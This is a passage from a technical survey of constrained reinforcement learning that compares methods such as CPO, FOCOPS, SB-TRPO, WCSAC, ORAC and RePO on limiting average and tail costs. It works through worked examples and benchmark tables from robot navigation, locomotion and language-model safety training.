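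FOCOPS, the method in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, avoids calculations with the curvature H. It first works out the ideal action probabilities for each state, regardless of what the network can represent, and then trains the network towards them with ordinary gradient steps. The ideal probabilities are:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A_R(s,a)-\lambda A_C(s,a)}{T}\Big)$$

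T controls how far the policy moves. The shortcut through a hazard has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. With T = 1.5, the update multiplies the shortcut's probability by 1.4 at λ = 0.5 and by 0.5 at λ = 1, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. FOCOPS updates λ gradually from the measured excess, so λ can lag as it does in PPO-Lagrangian.

CRPO, which has no multiplier, takes a step that lowers cost if the estimated cost is over the limit and a step that raises reward otherwise. In the two-number example with full steps, the cost goes from 22 to 30, then 20, 28, 18, 26 and so on. Over a full cycle of nine updates, the average cost is 24, but four of the nine policies are over the limit. Smaller steps would shrink these swings. *SB-TRPO* describes a later method, PCRPO, which makes the switch less abrupt by combining the two directions and removing the parts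 that conflict.

All these methods constrain only the average cost, whereas *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO's update to constrain the tail of the cost distribution.

### Penalties that begin below the limit

CPO's λ is zero until a step would cross the limit, whereas *barrier methods* penalize cost before then. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), an older method of this type, adds a logarithm of the remaining distance to the limit to the objective. The penalty grows without bound as the distance approaches zero, and the logarithm is undefined for a policy over the limit. IPO therefore needs every policy during training to stay within the limit, which is hard to ensure with noisy estimates.

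Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, replace the last part of the barrier with a straight line. If z is the predicted cost minus the limit, one extra unit of cost reduces the objective by:

$$\lambda(z)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\tau\,|z|} & \text{if } z\le -1/\tau^2\\[6pt] \tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The setting τ caps the weight on cost, so the penalty also works for policies over the limit. In the two-route example with τ = 5, the weight reaches the critical value of 2.5 when the average cost is 0.08 below the limit. The best policy then takes route A 46% of the time, with an average cost of 3.92 and a reward of 5.3 instead of 5.5. If the cap is too low, the penalty no longer enforces the limit. With τ = 2, the weight can never reach 2.5, so the best policy always takes A and incurs a cost of 5 in every episode.

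Yang and colleagues also add a bonus for exploring near the limit. The bonus uses the absolute value of the cost advantage, so an action that raises cost can get the same bonus as one that lowers it.

The method was tested on four speed-limit tasks with six seeds. The limits were half the cost of an unconstrained agent, much looser than a limit of 25. Each table cell shows the average cost, then the reward.

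| Task and limit | IPO | FOCOPS | TRPO-Lagrangian | Proactive CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 247, 1,096 | 254, 1,152 | 259, 1,307 | 239, 1,342 |
| Walker, 333 | 344, 3,138 | 386, 3,084 | 295, 2,785 | 313, 3,572 |
| Ant, 465 | 505, 3,966 | 443, 3,388 | 467, 3,444 | 449, 3,752 |
| Half-cheetah, 450 | 476, 3,835 | 518, 3,111 | 515, 3,303 | 432, 3,747 |

TRPO-Lagrangian combines a trust region with a learned Lagrange multiplier, λ. Proactive CPO was the only one of these four methods to keep its average cost within every limit, and it lost little or no reward in doing so. IPO earned more reward on the ant and half-cheetah tasks but exceeded the cost limit on both.

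C-TRPO builds a barrier into the trust region by adding a term to the KL divergence, so that the region contains only policies within the cost limit. It still needs a CPO-style recovery phase when an estimation error puts the policy over the limit.

### Updates for episodes of fixed length

Most of these methods constrain a discounted cost over an endless task. *e-COP* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) instead constrains the average undiscounted total cost over an episode of fixed length. Its policy can depend on the time step, because the best action may change as the episode nears its end.

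The idealised version of e-COP solves one optimisation problem per time step, from the last step back to the first. The practical version replaces CPO's matrix calculations with a penalty. If z is again the predicted excess over the limit, the price of one more unit of cost is:

$$\max(0,\ \lambda+\beta z)$$

With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, the penalty starts when the cost is 5 below the limit, rises to 1 at the limit and reaches 2 when the cost is 5 above it. The term βz provides damping, as the proportional term does in PID control. Agnihotri and colleagues found that e-COP was best or nearly best among the methods they compared on Safety Gym tasks, and that it avoided the oscillations seen with FOCOPS.

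### Setting the limit to zero

When the cost limit is zero, the average and per-episode constraints are equivalent. *SB-TRPO* argues that zero is the right limit when any cost means a catastrophe. It addresses only the safety of the final policy and assumes that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting.

CPO handles this target badly because, on a hard task, hardly any policy has a predicted cost of zero. It therefore spends much of its time in recovery, where it ignores reward. *SB-TRPO* proves that CPO can get stuck this way. Suppose a robot can enter a room where one action earns reward safely and another is dangerous. An untrained robot sometimes picks the dangerous action, so entering the room has a positive expected cost. CPO never makes entering more likely, even while the robot is learning to behave safely inside. If the robot starts out entering 30% of the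 time, it never earns more than 30% of the reward available to a safe policy.

SB-TRPO asks for a fixed share of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, 75% in the main experiments. It calculates the best step for reward and the best step for cost, then mixes them with just enough of the cost step to reach the required reduction. In the two-number example, the reward step raises cost by 8 and the cost step lowers it by 10. The mixture has to lower cost by 7.5, so it is 86% cost step:

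$$0.14\times(0.8,\ 0.6)+0.86\times(-1,\ 0)\approx(-0.75,\ 0.08)$$

Reward falls by about 2.8, compared with 4 for CPO's recovery step. The mixture takes little compute, but it is an approximation. The best step with the same cost reduction, (−0.75, 0.66), would lower reward by only 1.0.

*SB-TRPO* proves that, for finite problems and exact updates, the cost converges to the lowest achievable value and the reward to the best possible at that cost. For the practical update, it proves only that a sufficiently small step with exact gradients lowers cost, and that reward doesn't fall if the cost step doesn't point against the reward gradient.

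The experiments covered seven tasks, with the navigation tasks at level 2. Training lasted twenty million steps with five seeds, and every baseline had a cost limit of zero. Each cell below gives the share of episodes with no cost, then the average reward, counting the reward as zero for any episode with a cost.

| Method | Car, circling | Point, Goal | Car, Push | Swimmer, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
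| SB-TRPO | 99%, 7.5 | 68%, 1.6 | 71%, 0.38 | 98%, 48 |
| CPO | 99%, 0.96 | 86%, −1.3 | 93%, −1.3 | 99%, −3.8 |
| PCPO | 89%, 11 | 81%, −1.3 | 82%, −0.48 | 13%, 5 |
| FOCOPS | 96%, 8.1 | 34%, 2.2 | 72%, 0.05 | 88%, 15 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86%, 7.5 | 47%, 1.3 | 65%, −0.13 | 57%, 18 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81%, 11 | 79%, 0.09 | 89%, −0.19 | 33%, 1.3 |

CPO often had the most cost-free episodes, but largely because it didn't do the task. In the circling task, for example, its car drove back and forth near the centre. SB-TRPO kept a useful amount of reward in all four tasks. On the hopper, though, CPO and FOCOPS also had practically no costly episodes and got slightly more reward than SB-TRPO.

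None of the methods came close to per-episode safety on the harder tasks. On the Goal task, SB-TRPO's average cost over all episodes was 18, which would meet the usual limit of 25. But only 32% of its episodes had any cost, so those episodes averaged about 56.

The trade-off between safety and reward is clearest in a variant of SB-TRPO with learned critics. When the required share of the cost reduction rose from 75% to 80%, the proportion of cost-free episodes on the Goal task rose from 51% to 69%, but the reward from cost-free episodes fell from 5.0 to 1.7. With the car, the proportion of cost-free episodes rose from 40% to 62%, and the reward from them fell from 5.9 to 2.3.

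*SB-TRPO* also reran several baselines with a cost limit of 15 instead of zero. It concludes that on the easier tasks they became less safe without gaining much reward, but CPO's reward from cost-free episodes in the circling task rose from 0.96 to 8.3, while its share of cost-free episodes fell from 99% to 54%. Part of CPO's poor reward therefore comes from the zero limit, which it wasn't designed for.

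With a zero limit, the multiplier λ in Lagrangian methods can rise but never fall, because cost is never negative, so a penalty that becomes too large stays too large.

### CPO and Lagrangian methods on industrial tasks

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on planning problems such as running power plants, managing stock and blending fuels. Most of the problems have no randomness, so a conventional optimisation program can calculate the best possible reward. The cost limit was 25. The next table covers seven of the eight algorithms in eight test cases. A method counts as undominated in a case if no other had both a higher reward and a lower cost.

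| Algorithm | Cases within the limit | Cases undominated |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 7 |
| CPO | 4 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 3 | 3 |
| CRPO | 3 | 1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2 | 4 |
| SAC with PID | 1 | 3 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 1 | 1 |

The last three algorithms learn from stored data collected under earlier policies, and they met the limit least often. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO both learn from fresh data inside a trust region and differ mainly in how they set λ. TRPO-Lagrangian, which accumulates λ, did slightly better on the limit and much better on the trade-off between reward and cost. This may be because accumulating λ averages out noise over many batches, while CPO's λ depends on a single batch.

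No algorithm did well on blending or on the two production-scheduling problems, where none met the limit while earning a reward within 35% of the optimum. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the constraints. A small change in an action can start a different sequence of tasks or exhaust a shared resource, so the cost jumps. A method that estimates cost from its slope at the current policy cannot predict such a jump, however small its trust region.

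## How often do policies with an acceptable average cost exceed the limit in single episodes?

Most published evaluations report only the average cost, so they don't show how often single episodes exceed the limit. In the few that recorded every episode, some trained policies met the limit on average, but their worst tenth of episodes had costs three to ten times the limit. Several methods directly constrain the high-cost tail of the distribution. They have worked well on speed-limit tasks but less reliably on tasks with many hazards.

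### Two ways to limit the tail

A *chance constraint* limits how often an episode may exceed the limit. Jiang and colleagues write it as:

$$P(C>d)\le\alpha$$

A CVaR constraint limits the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du\ \le\ d$$

Here F_C⁻¹(u) is the *u-quantile*, the cost that a fraction u of episodes stay at or below. With 100 recorded episodes and α = 0.1, the formula reduces to the average of the ten highest episode costs.

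Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that costs 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other ten. With a limit of 25, its scores are:

| Measure | Value | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 10 | yes |
| Share of episodes over 25 | 10% | yes if α = 0.1, no if α = 0.05 |
| Average of the worst half | 20 | yes |
| Average of the worst fifth | 50 | no |
| Average of the worst tenth | 100 | no |

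A chance constraint ignores how far episodes exceed the limit, so the policy would get the same score whether those episodes cost 26 or 1,000. CVaR depends on both their number and their size, and it is stricter at the same α. If the worst tenth of episodes cost at most 25 on average, no more than a tenth can cost over 25. The choice of α matters a lot, though, since this policy passes a CVaR constraint on the worst half of episodes.

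The example is also the most extreme one possible for its average. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove that for nonnegative costs

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}$$

with equality when all of the cost falls in the worst fraction α. An average of 25 therefore allows the worst tenth to average 250. In the other direction, an average of at most 2.5 guarantees that the worst tenth stays within 25, so a much lower average limit is a crude way to control the tail.

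The average cost is an even weaker guide to how many episodes go slightly over the limit. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent takes two steps. At each step it can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, for no reward and no cost. The limit is 1.95. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an average cost of 1.8, but 81% of its episodes exceed the limit with a cost of 2.

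### Why a mean-driven multiplier misses the tail

The policy that costs 0 or 100 and a policy that costs exactly 10 in every episode are both 15 below the limit on average, so the usual rule lowers λ by 15η for either one. The expected penalty is also 10λ for both, so the folded reward doesn't separate them. If the erratic policy earns slightly more reward, training will favor it.

If the rule for λ instead used the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, λ would still fall by 15η for the steady policy but would rise by 75η for the erratic one. Keswani and colleagues prove that this signal is higher than the usual one unless all recent episodes cost the same, in which case the two are equal. λ therefore rises faster after violations and then falls more slowly.

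### Five algorithms on three navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming measured the costs of the worst episodes under standard methods. They trained each policy for a million steps with a cost limit of 25, then ran the final version for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. During these tests, the policy took its average action instead of sampling one. They call a policy *tail-safe* if its worst ten episodes cost at most 25 on average.

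| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Reward | Average cost | Worst tenth | Worst tenth ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
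| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of these results is tail-safe, but in eight of the nine rows the average cost is also over the limit, so an ordinary evaluation would have caught the problem. The exception is CPO on PointGoal1, where the cost averages 19 over all episodes and 139 over the worst tenth. That tenth accounts for 73% of the total cost, and the remaining episodes average about 6.

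A later experiment in the same study produced two more such cases on PointPush1. SAC-Lagrangian's cost averaged 8 over all episodes and 76 over the worst tenth. For OQ-SAC, which Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, the averages were 20 and 204, so practically all of the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes, as in the textbook example.

These three cases share a weakness in that the policies barely did their task. CPO earned about a ninth of the reward of the best methods on PointGoal1, and both policies on PointPush1 earned roughly nothing. Yang and colleagues had found a more worrying case in a simpler task with a fixed goal and fixed hazards. With a limit of 15, SAC-Lagrangian learned to reach the goal at an average cost of 14.3, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 141.8. Plain SAC, trained without any limit, had a higher average (21.7) but a much lower average in its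 worst tenth (56.5). The constraint had reduced the overall average by a third but made the average of the worst tenth two and a half times as high. These figures come from 300 test episodes over three seeds, so one bad training run could account for much of the high cost in the worst tenth.

### How tail-constrained methods work

Yang and colleagues designed WCSAC, short for Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, to constrain CVaR. It changes SAC-Lagrangian in three places.

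1. The cost critic estimates a distribution. One network predicts the mean μ of the cost still to come after an action, and another predicts its variance σ².
2. The policy maximises reward minus λ times the CVaR of future cost, where SAC-Lagrangian would use the mean.
3. λ rises when the estimated CVaR is above the limit and falls when it is below.

WCSAC assumes that future cost follows a bell curve, which gives a simple formula:

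$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(s,a)=\mu(s,a)+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\,\sigma(s,a)$$

φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The factor in front of σ is about 1.75 for the worst tenth, 0.8 for the worst half and 0.2 for the worst 90%. If two actions both have an expected future cost of 10, but one has a standard deviation of 2 and the other 30, the estimates for the worst tenth are 13.5 and 63. An ordinary cost critic would rate the two actions as equally safe.

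A bell curve fits rare, very high costs poorly. The policy whose episodes cost either 0 or 100 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives an average of 63 for the worst tenth of episodes, but the true average is 100. In a later journal article, Yang, Simão and colleagues acknowledge that the bell-curve version may underestimate cost, and they compare it with a more conservative version whose critic predicts quantiles.

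A *quantile critic* estimates the cost distribution without assuming its shape. It learns each quantile by weighting underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 90% quantile, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the best prediction is the cost that one outcome in ten exceeds. Averaging the highest predicted quantiles gives an estimate of CVaR.

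In the task with fixed hazards and a limit of 15, the cost in WCSAC's worst tenth of episodes was 31.4 when it was trained on the worst 90% of episodes, 17.9 when trained on the worst half and 14.3 when trained on the worst tenth. Only the last setting kept this cost under the limit. Its average cost was 1.4, less than a tenth of the limit, and its reward was −0.43, compared with 0.27 for SAC-Lagrangian and 0.97 without a limit.

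The critic's CVaR differs from the CVaR of whole episodes because it is discounted and covers only the cost still to come. A robot that has used 24 of its 25 units of cost gets the same estimate as one in the same position that has used none.

The idea also works with other policy updates. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) describes a trust-region version as well as the Lagrangian one, and reports that both violated constraints less often than methods that limit the mean cost.

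### Driving the multiplier with real episodes

WCSAC updates λ from its critic's estimate, which may be too low. In Safe Langevin Soft Actor-Critic (SL-SAC), Keswani and colleagues instead update λ from the CVaR of recently finished episodes' costs, much as PPO-Lagrangian uses their mean. The policy update still relies on a quantile critic, so the critic's errors matter. Keswani and colleagues prove that a typical quantile error of δ changes the CVaR estimate by at most δ/√α. This bound is 1.4δ for the worst half of outcomes and 3.2δ for the worst tenth, so the critic has to be more accurate when CVaR covers a smaller tail. A safety margin of δ/√α would cover the error, but they don't use one because δ is unknown in practice.

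In tests on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds, SL-SAC's average cost was under the limit of 25 on every task, and on seven it was the lowest of six off-policy methods. On the ant task, for example, SL-SAC had a cost of 3.6 and a reward of 3,104, while SAC-Lagrangian had a cost of 13.7 and a reward of 1,707.

However, these results show little about the tail. SL-SAC was trained on the worst *half* of episodes, and the policy costing 0 or 100 would meet that criterion. The main results include only average costs. On three tasks the average was below 2.5, so the worst tenth of episodes must have been within the limit, at least when averaged over seeds. On PointGoal1 the average was 16.9, so the worst tenth could have averaged as much as 169.

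### When caution stops the agent from exploring

An agent that avoids episodes with very high costs may never find the safe way to do its task. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in a small maze with a cost limit of 5 and two paths to a goal. The long path always costs 4. The short path normally costs 2, but it costs 20 in some episodes, when there is a guard on it. The agent can't observe whether the guard is there.

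If the guard appears in 15% of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average:

$$0.85\times 2+0.15\times 20=4.7$$

The short path therefore meets the limit on average but breaks it in 15% of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian settled on the short path in all ten training runs. WCSAC, trained on the worst 5% of episodes, should have chosen the long path, but did so in only six of ten runs. When the guard was present in 10% of episodes, WCSAC chose the long path in only three runs. The WCSAC agents that didn't choose the long path took neither path, probably because they overestimated the long path's cost and stopped trying it.

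McCarthy and colleagues' method, ORAC, separates exploring from learning. It trains several critics, and where they disagree, it collects data using a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of tail cost, so the agent tries actions that might be good. It then trains the policy on that data, still using the cautious objective. ORAC found the long path in ten runs out of ten with the more frequent guard and eight out of ten with the rarer one. It is designed only to produce a safe final policy and doesn't guarantee safety while exploring.

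Another experiment tested heating control for a building with random power cuts. The limit was 720 per month-long episode, and all the tail-averse agents trained on the worst 5% of episodes. SAC-Lagrangian had a cost of 773 on average and 861 in the worst 5% of episodes. ORAC reduced these to 630 and 703, but its reward fell from −606 to −1,299. Costs in the worst episodes were only about 11% above the average, compared with a tenfold gap on PointPush1. Every month brings some discomfort, whereas a robot can finish most episodes without touching a hazard and occasionally get stuck in one.

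### Stronger constraints on navigation tasks

Tetteh and Fleming found no tail-safe policy among the standard methods, so they tried four stronger kinds of constraint on PointGoal1 and two of the four on PointButton1. They did 38 training runs, one for each setting.

- *Feasibility gating* (13 runs) trains a critic to predict whether the agent can avoid violations from a given state. Where it can, the policy maximises reward. Elsewhere, it minimises predicted violations.
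- *Budget as state* (4 runs) tells the policy what fraction of the episode's cost limit is left and replaces the reward with a penalty once nothing is.
- *A tail-driven multiplier* (12 runs) updates λ from the ten most recent episodes, using either the worst one or the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The critic remains an ordinary one.
- *A quantile critic* (9 runs) adds a tail estimate for each state and action, as in the methods above.

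All four methods failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost increased, reward fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes still cost more than about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. Telling the policy its remaining budget failed too, although four single-seed runs are a weak test of it. The methods with a multiplier kept a high reward only when λ was close to zero, and their average cost was then far over the limit.

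A robot that gives up on its goals and earns nothing can still be unsafe, because it can start near a hazard, drift into it and stay there for hundreds of steps. Tetteh and Fleming don't establish the cause, but they suggest that hazards occupy places the robot has to pass through, so a penalty on cost also discourages the task.

### Locomotion tasks

On tasks with a speed limit, several methods earned high rewards while keeping the average cost of their worst tenth of episodes within the cost limit. Each table cell shows that average cost, then the reward. OQ-SAC combines ORAC's optimistic exploration and quantile critics with a fixed λ for each task.

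| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0, 2,868 | 597, 3,255 | 581, 3,146 |
| Hopper | 1.0, 877 | 97, 1,164 | 18, 517 |
| Ant | 0.9, 2,656 | 6.1, 2,909 | 15, 171 |
| Walker | 10.7, 1,617 | 6.8, 1,273 | 54, 551 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on the walker. SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains only the mean, was tail-safe in every run on the ant and the walker. PPO-Lagrangian had at least one unsafe run on every task, even on tasks where the table shows an average cost under 25.

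The tail estimate itself mattered little. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced CVaR with the mean in OQ-SAC's penalty, the policy was still tail-safe in every run on the half-cheetah and hopper tasks, and its reward on the hopper rose from 877 to 1,246. Training SAC-Lagrangian with a lower limit also made it tail-safe in single runs, with a limit of 10 on the half-cheetah (reward 1,693) and 5 on the hopper (reward 1,000). If a method can bring the average cost close to zero without losing the reward, the tail must also come down, by the inequality above.

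Modelling the tail of the cost distribution was not enough on its own, either. WCSAC with a fixed λ was safe on the half-cheetah and the ant, but its reward on the ant was −683. On the hopper, the worst tenth of episodes had a cost of 180.

### What makes a tail controllable

Tetteh and Fleming argue that a method can control the tail of the cost distribution only if the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. This is possible under a speed limit because the robot can always run just below it. In 200 test episodes per task, OQ-SAC stayed within the cost limit in 100% of half-cheetah episodes and 99.5% of walker episodes, with median rewards above 2,900 for the policies tested. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had almost no reward. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes were both safe and high in reward.

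To examine this within one task, they varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and kept everything else fixed, including λ.

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within the limit | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

From one hazard to eight, the reward barely changed but the tail cost quadrupled. The run with two hazards didn't fit this pattern and didn't learn the task. Although 94 of its 100 episodes were within the limit, the other six must have had an average cost of at least 177 to produce its tail cost. It would pass a chance constraint at 10% but fail the CVaR constraint by a wide margin.

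Each row used only one seed, so the two-hazard result may just be a failed run, and the trend in the other rows could be partly luck. The fixed λ is a bigger problem because the test measures how the tail grows at only one penalty. A higher λ might have made the one-hazard policy tail-safe with little loss of reward.

The broader comparison has a similar gap, which Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge. Each locomotion task had at least one method that controlled the tail, and no navigation task did, so some other difference between the two groups could explain the result. Most figures come from three seeds, and each tail estimate comes from ten episodes.

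McCarthy and colleagues' results suggest that meeting the cost limit is possible in navigation tasks. They trained for five million steps instead of one million, with ten seeds, on versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with longer time steps and 400-step episodes. Their limit of 10 per episode allows the same share of bad steps as a limit of 25 in a 1,000-step episode. WCSAC and ORAC trained on the worst quarter of episodes. Each table cell shows the average cost, the cost of the worst quarter and the reward.

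| Method | PointGoal1 | PointButton1 |
|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 15.5, 31.0, 35.1 | 19.7, 36.1, 14.6 |
| WCSAC | 3.9, 10.6, 32.1 | 4.7, 11.4, 10.1 |
| ORAC | 3.9, 10.0, 32.8 | 4.7, 12.7, 11.2 |

On PointGoal1, ORAC brought the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes down to the limit and lost 7% of the reward. The average for the worst tenth isn't reported, but it can't have been more than 2.5 times the average for the worst quarter. It was therefore at most 25, or 2.5 times the limit, compared with at least 4.4 times in Tetteh and Fleming's evaluation. Longer training or the changed simulator may account for the difference. PointButton1 was harder, and both tail-averse methods stayed slightly over the limit even though they lost more reward. The differences between WCSAC and ORAC are small compared with the variation between seeds.

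### When each response is an episode

The same problem arises in training language models, where a single response to a prompt can count as an episode. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses with a high predicted reward.

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a *cost model* trained on judgements about harm. A response counts as unsafe if its cost is above zero. Safe RLHF then maximises helpfulness with PPO-Lagrangian, under the constraint that the average cost over all prompts and responses is at most zero.

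For the robots, an average limit of zero meant that practically no episode could have any cost. A language model can meet the same limit and still give unsafe responses, because safe responses have negative costs that can offset the costs of unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this *safety compensation*. In their example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint although half of its responses are unsafe.

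Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces negative costs with zero before averaging:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\min\big(\lambda+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C,0)\big],\ \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

In the example, the average becomes (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so λ rises, whereas Safe RLHF would lower it. RePO also applies the penalty only to unsafe responses and trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone. Because the average can't be negative, λ never falls, so it needs a cap.

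Peng and colleagues compared the methods on two small models. The figures in the second column come from the cost model, and those in the third come from GPT-4's judgments, mostly on other prompts.

| Model and method | Average cost | Unsafe, cost model | Unsafe, GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.2 | 56% | 76% | |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 9% | 49% | −0.71 |
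| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.9 | 4% | 28% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.5 | 58% | 78% | |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 23% | 54% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.4 | 9% | 31% | +0.16 |

With Safe RLHF, both models were far below the limit on average, yet 9% and 23% of their responses were unsafe according to the same cost model used in training. RePO reduced these shares by more than half. Part of the improvement on Llama may reflect RePO's much lower average cost there, but on Alpaca the two methods had similar averages. RePO aims to make every response safe, and it did not achieve this. GPT-4 still judged more than a quarter of the responses unsafe, so the cost model probably misses a good deal of harm.

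### Newer constraints for language models

Later work does not consistently limit the cost of individual responses. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also replaces negative values with zero, but only after averaging. In the example with costs of −10 and 5, its penalty is max(−2.5, 0) = 0, so the unsafe response is not penalized. The paper argues that limiting each response would make training focus on the worst case and become brittle. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts with a limit on the model's outputs and relaxes it to a limit on expected cost, which it says many earlier methods also do.

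Another approach compares whole distributions. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, want the trained model to have a lower cost than a reference model at every quantile. Their median responses should be safer, for instance, and so should their worst 1%. In training, they require a minimum total improvement κ:

$$\int_0^1\max\big(F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(u)-F_{\pi}^{-1}(u),\ 0\big)\,du\ \ge\ \kappa$$

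F_ref⁻¹ and F_π⁻¹ are the cost quantiles of the reference model and the trained model. This version is weaker than the goal because it counts improvements and ignores deterioration. Suppose every response of the reference model costs 10, while the trained model's responses cost 0 nine times out of ten and 100 otherwise. The formula gives an improvement of 9, although the worst tenth of responses now cost ten times as much. Chittepu and colleagues also propose weighting the quantiles, which can correct this. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the improvement in this example is zero. They report that their models were similarly helpful to those trained with Safe RLHF and less harmful, including on prompts from a different benchmark.

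CVaR has also been applied to rewards in RLHF. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse form of RLHF that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses to each prompt. This discourages bad responses but does not set a limit on harm.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) applies a chance constraint to ordinary fine-tuning on example responses, not to reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning a model on new data can undo its safety training. The paper measures this by how much the log-probability of each safe response falls, using a fixed set of prompts paired with safe responses. The constraint allows a fall of more than 0.1 on at most 5% of these examples.

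Counting violations gives no slope for training to follow, since a small change in the model usually leaves the count the same. They therefore replace the count with a ramp that is never below it. If Δ is the fall for one example, the ramp at their settings is:

$$\max\big(1+10(\Delta-0.1),\ 0\big)=\max(10\Delta,\ 0)$$

An example with a fall of 0.1 counts as one violation, one with a fall of 0.05 as half a violation, and one with a fall of 0.5 as five. If the average of these values is at most 0.05, the chance constraint holds. So the method again enforces a limit on an average, but a very strict one. Improvements count as zero, so they can't offset losses on other examples, and the average fall can be at most 0.005.

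At each training step, the method makes the smallest change to the ordinary update that keeps this average under control, much as CPO does for expected cost. Entesari and Fazlyab tested it on three models with up to nine billion parameters, using fine-tuning data that was half deliberately harmful. They found that it consistently did better than existing defences. The calculation is exact only if it uses every safety example. In practice it uses small batches, whose sampling error can let violations through, so Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin.

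## Does telling the policy how much budget remains make every episode comply?

Limiting the tail of the cost distribution makes very costly episodes rarer, but the policy's input still doesn't include the cost accumulated so far in the episode. *State augmentation* adds it. This extra input doesn't enforce a limit unless training also discourages exceeding it, so *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is gone. In theory, the best policy then never exceeds the limit, as long as the task allows such a policy. In tests, the trained policies stayed within the limit in every episode of a pendulum task but exceeded it in a few Safety Gym episodes.

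### Rationing requires a memory

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. An agent can go left or right. Going left earns a reward, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to where it started. Going right ends the episode. If the limit is 3 units of damage, the best plan is to go left three times and then right.

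A policy that observes only the agent's position cannot carry out this plan, because the position is the same every time. It has to go left with some fixed probability p, so it goes left at least four times with probability p⁴. In the table, each left move earns a reward of 1.

| Policy | Average damage | Average reward | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left with probability 75% | 3 | 3 | 32% |
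| Left with probability 50% | 1 | 1 | 6% |
| Never left | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Left until the budget is used up | 3 | 3 | 0% |

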